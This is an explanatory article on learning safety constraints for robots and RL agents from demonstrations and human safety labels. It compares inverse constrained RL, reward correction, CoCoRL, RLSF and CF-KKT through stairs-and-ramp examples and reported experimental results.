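People often can't write down the limits they follow, but a program can try to infer them from demonstrations. Many combinations of reward and limit fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the ramp may be avoiding falls or may like ramps. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, researchers usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward and inferring only the limit.

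*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to use a known reward r. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a cost function c such that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for r under a limit on that cost. Inverse reward correction learns a term Δr such that the same policy is optimal for r + Δr without a cost limit.

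The correction needs less data than a learned cost. In that analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples is higher for the cost by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice may be much smaller. The extra data is used to estimate which avoided actions would have earned the demonstrator more reward. Only those actions can be inferred to be off limits, because the demonstrator had no reason to take the others even if they were allowed. For example, if the stairs took 4 minutes and the ramp 3, choosing the ramp would provide no information about falls.

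A learned cost is safer in a new environment than a learned correction to the reward. Suppose the stairs take 1 minute and the ramp takes 3, and a demonstrator who accepts no risk of falling always takes the ramp. Any correction that adds more than 2 minutes to the stairs explains this choice, and suppose the learner settles on 3. In another building, where the ramp takes 6 minutes, the stairs count as 4 minutes after the correction, so the robot takes them. A robot that had instead learned a cost that puts the stairs off limits would take the ramp however long it took.

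A change in the dynamics can also cancel the correction. If the learner instead adds 25 minutes for each fall, the dry stairs take an average of 3.5 minutes and the robot takes the ramp. On new stairs with a fall probability of 0.05, the average drops to 2.25 minutes and the robot climbs them, although the demonstrator would still refuse to. Yue and colleagues prove that learned costs preserve safety where the dangerous parts of the two environments overlap, and that differences in reward or dynamics can offset a correction. Neither method detects a new kind of danger.

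Earlier experiments reportedly found no loss of performance from using corrections, but they concentrated on imitating the demonstrator. If the robot will stay in the building where people gave the demonstrations, and its task won't change, the extra data for a separate cost may therefore not be worth collecting.

#### When the reward is unknown as well

Ignoring a limit can also distort what a learner infers about the reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a person chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, at a temperature of 1. Without a limit, the person would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent. A learner that ignores the rule infers from the 75 per cent that the rewards differ by about 1.1 instead of 2, and would choose the second action too rarely if someone lifted the rule. A learner that accounts for the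 rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety in this setting, but that the paper's method, CoCoRL, can. CoCoRL relies on convexity. If two people both keep their average costs below a limit, any mixture of their policies does too. Once the robot has seen one person always take the dry ramp and another take the dry stairs half the time, it can safely take the stairs on up to half of its trips. It doesn't need to know what either person wanted, but it can't tell whether taking the stairs more often would be safe.

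Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn one overall reward and then split it. From a set of task rewards chosen beforehand, they select the one whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's, and they treat the rest of the overall reward as the constraint. In one test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The task reward used only the positions of the tray and the goal, so the requirement to keep the object upright became part of the constraint.

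The robot could then use the constraint with new objects and new goals. Across three simulated tasks, success rates in new situations were up to 72 per cent higher than with the next best method. But the split between task reward and constraint depends on the set of task rewards. If the demonstrator also moved slowly out of habit, and the set covered only positions, the habit would become part of the constraint.

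### Learning harm from labels

Demonstrations aren't always available, for instance when a robot's body is very different from a person's. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume the reward and the cost limit are known and learn the cost from people's judgements of the agent's own behaviour. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a person watches a recording and labels each segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, and safe otherwise.

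The label on an unsafe segment doesn't show which state made it unsafe. RLSF gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the states. With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe equals the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to states where this share is below one half, and 0 to the others. The more natural method, multiplying the probabilities that each state is safe, makes training unstable because the product quickly approaches zero. For example, if each of 100 states is safe with probability 0.95, the whole segment is safe with probability 0.006.

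If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the classifier always labels it unsafe. A safe state is mistakenly assigned a cost if it appears mostly in unsafe segments. The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. This guarantee requires feedback on every state, and a neural network trained on limited data only approximates the ideal classifier.

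The mistakes can depend on the conditions in which people gave the labels. Suppose they label whole trips on stairs so wet that the robot falls 60 per cent of the time. The labels correctly assign a cost to lying at the bottom after a fall, but they also wrongly assign one to being on the stairs. In dry weather, a robot with these costs and a limit of 0.05 could take the stairs on fewer than one trip in 20, instead of on half of its trips. Labels from dry weather would assign a cost only to the fall, and that cost would still be correct in rain. Shorter segments also reduce the problem, but people then have to label more of them.

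RLSF saves effort by having people label a recording only when it contains enough states they haven't judged before, so they get fewer requests as training goes on. On standard safety tests and simulated driving, the agents did nearly as well as agents that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues also reused a learned cost to train an agent with a different body, without collecting more labels.

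### Learning limits without unsafe data

In RLSF, people can label unsafe behaviour only after it has been observed. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only demonstrations that stay within the limit. Its method, CF-KKT, generates the unsafe examples inside a world model.

1. It learns the dynamics from the expert's recorded steps.
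2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened.
3. It compares the predicted reward with that of the expert's own actions, including an estimate of what each final state is worth.
4. It trains a neural network to mark the altered stretches with higher rewards as forbidden. The same training keeps the demonstrations permitted and pushes the network towards the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that describe a constrained optimum.

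If an expert earns the most reward possible within the limit on harm, any alternative that would have earned more must break that limit. The proof assumes that the expert is perfect and that the method uses the true dynamics and values. If the learned model wrongly predicts that a harmless shortcut is faster, the method will mark the shortcut as forbidden. The method also learns nothing about dangers that offer no gain in reward.

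Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four simulated mazes with unknown obstacles. On average, the predicted and true forbidden areas overlapped on 71 per cent of the area covered by either, compared with 43 per cent for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. A planner using the learned maps broke the true limit less often in every maze. In one maze, violations fell from 17.4 to 4.2 per cent of steps. A planner with the true map still broke the limit on 1.8 per cent of steps there, because the controller sometimes cut across corners.

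The next experiments used five simulated robot tasks. CF-KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from weaker policies. The new method reduced violations by between 35 and 97 per cent. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per thousand steps and the reward rose slightly. For another, they fell from 88 to 3, but the reward dropped by about a tenth.

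Zhang and colleagues had to tune the training separately for each environment, and their main method requires a known reward. An error in that reward can look like a safety limit. If an expert avoids the stairs because they are noisy and the reward covers only travel time, the method will classify the stairs as forbidden, although a small penalty for noise would have explained the choice.
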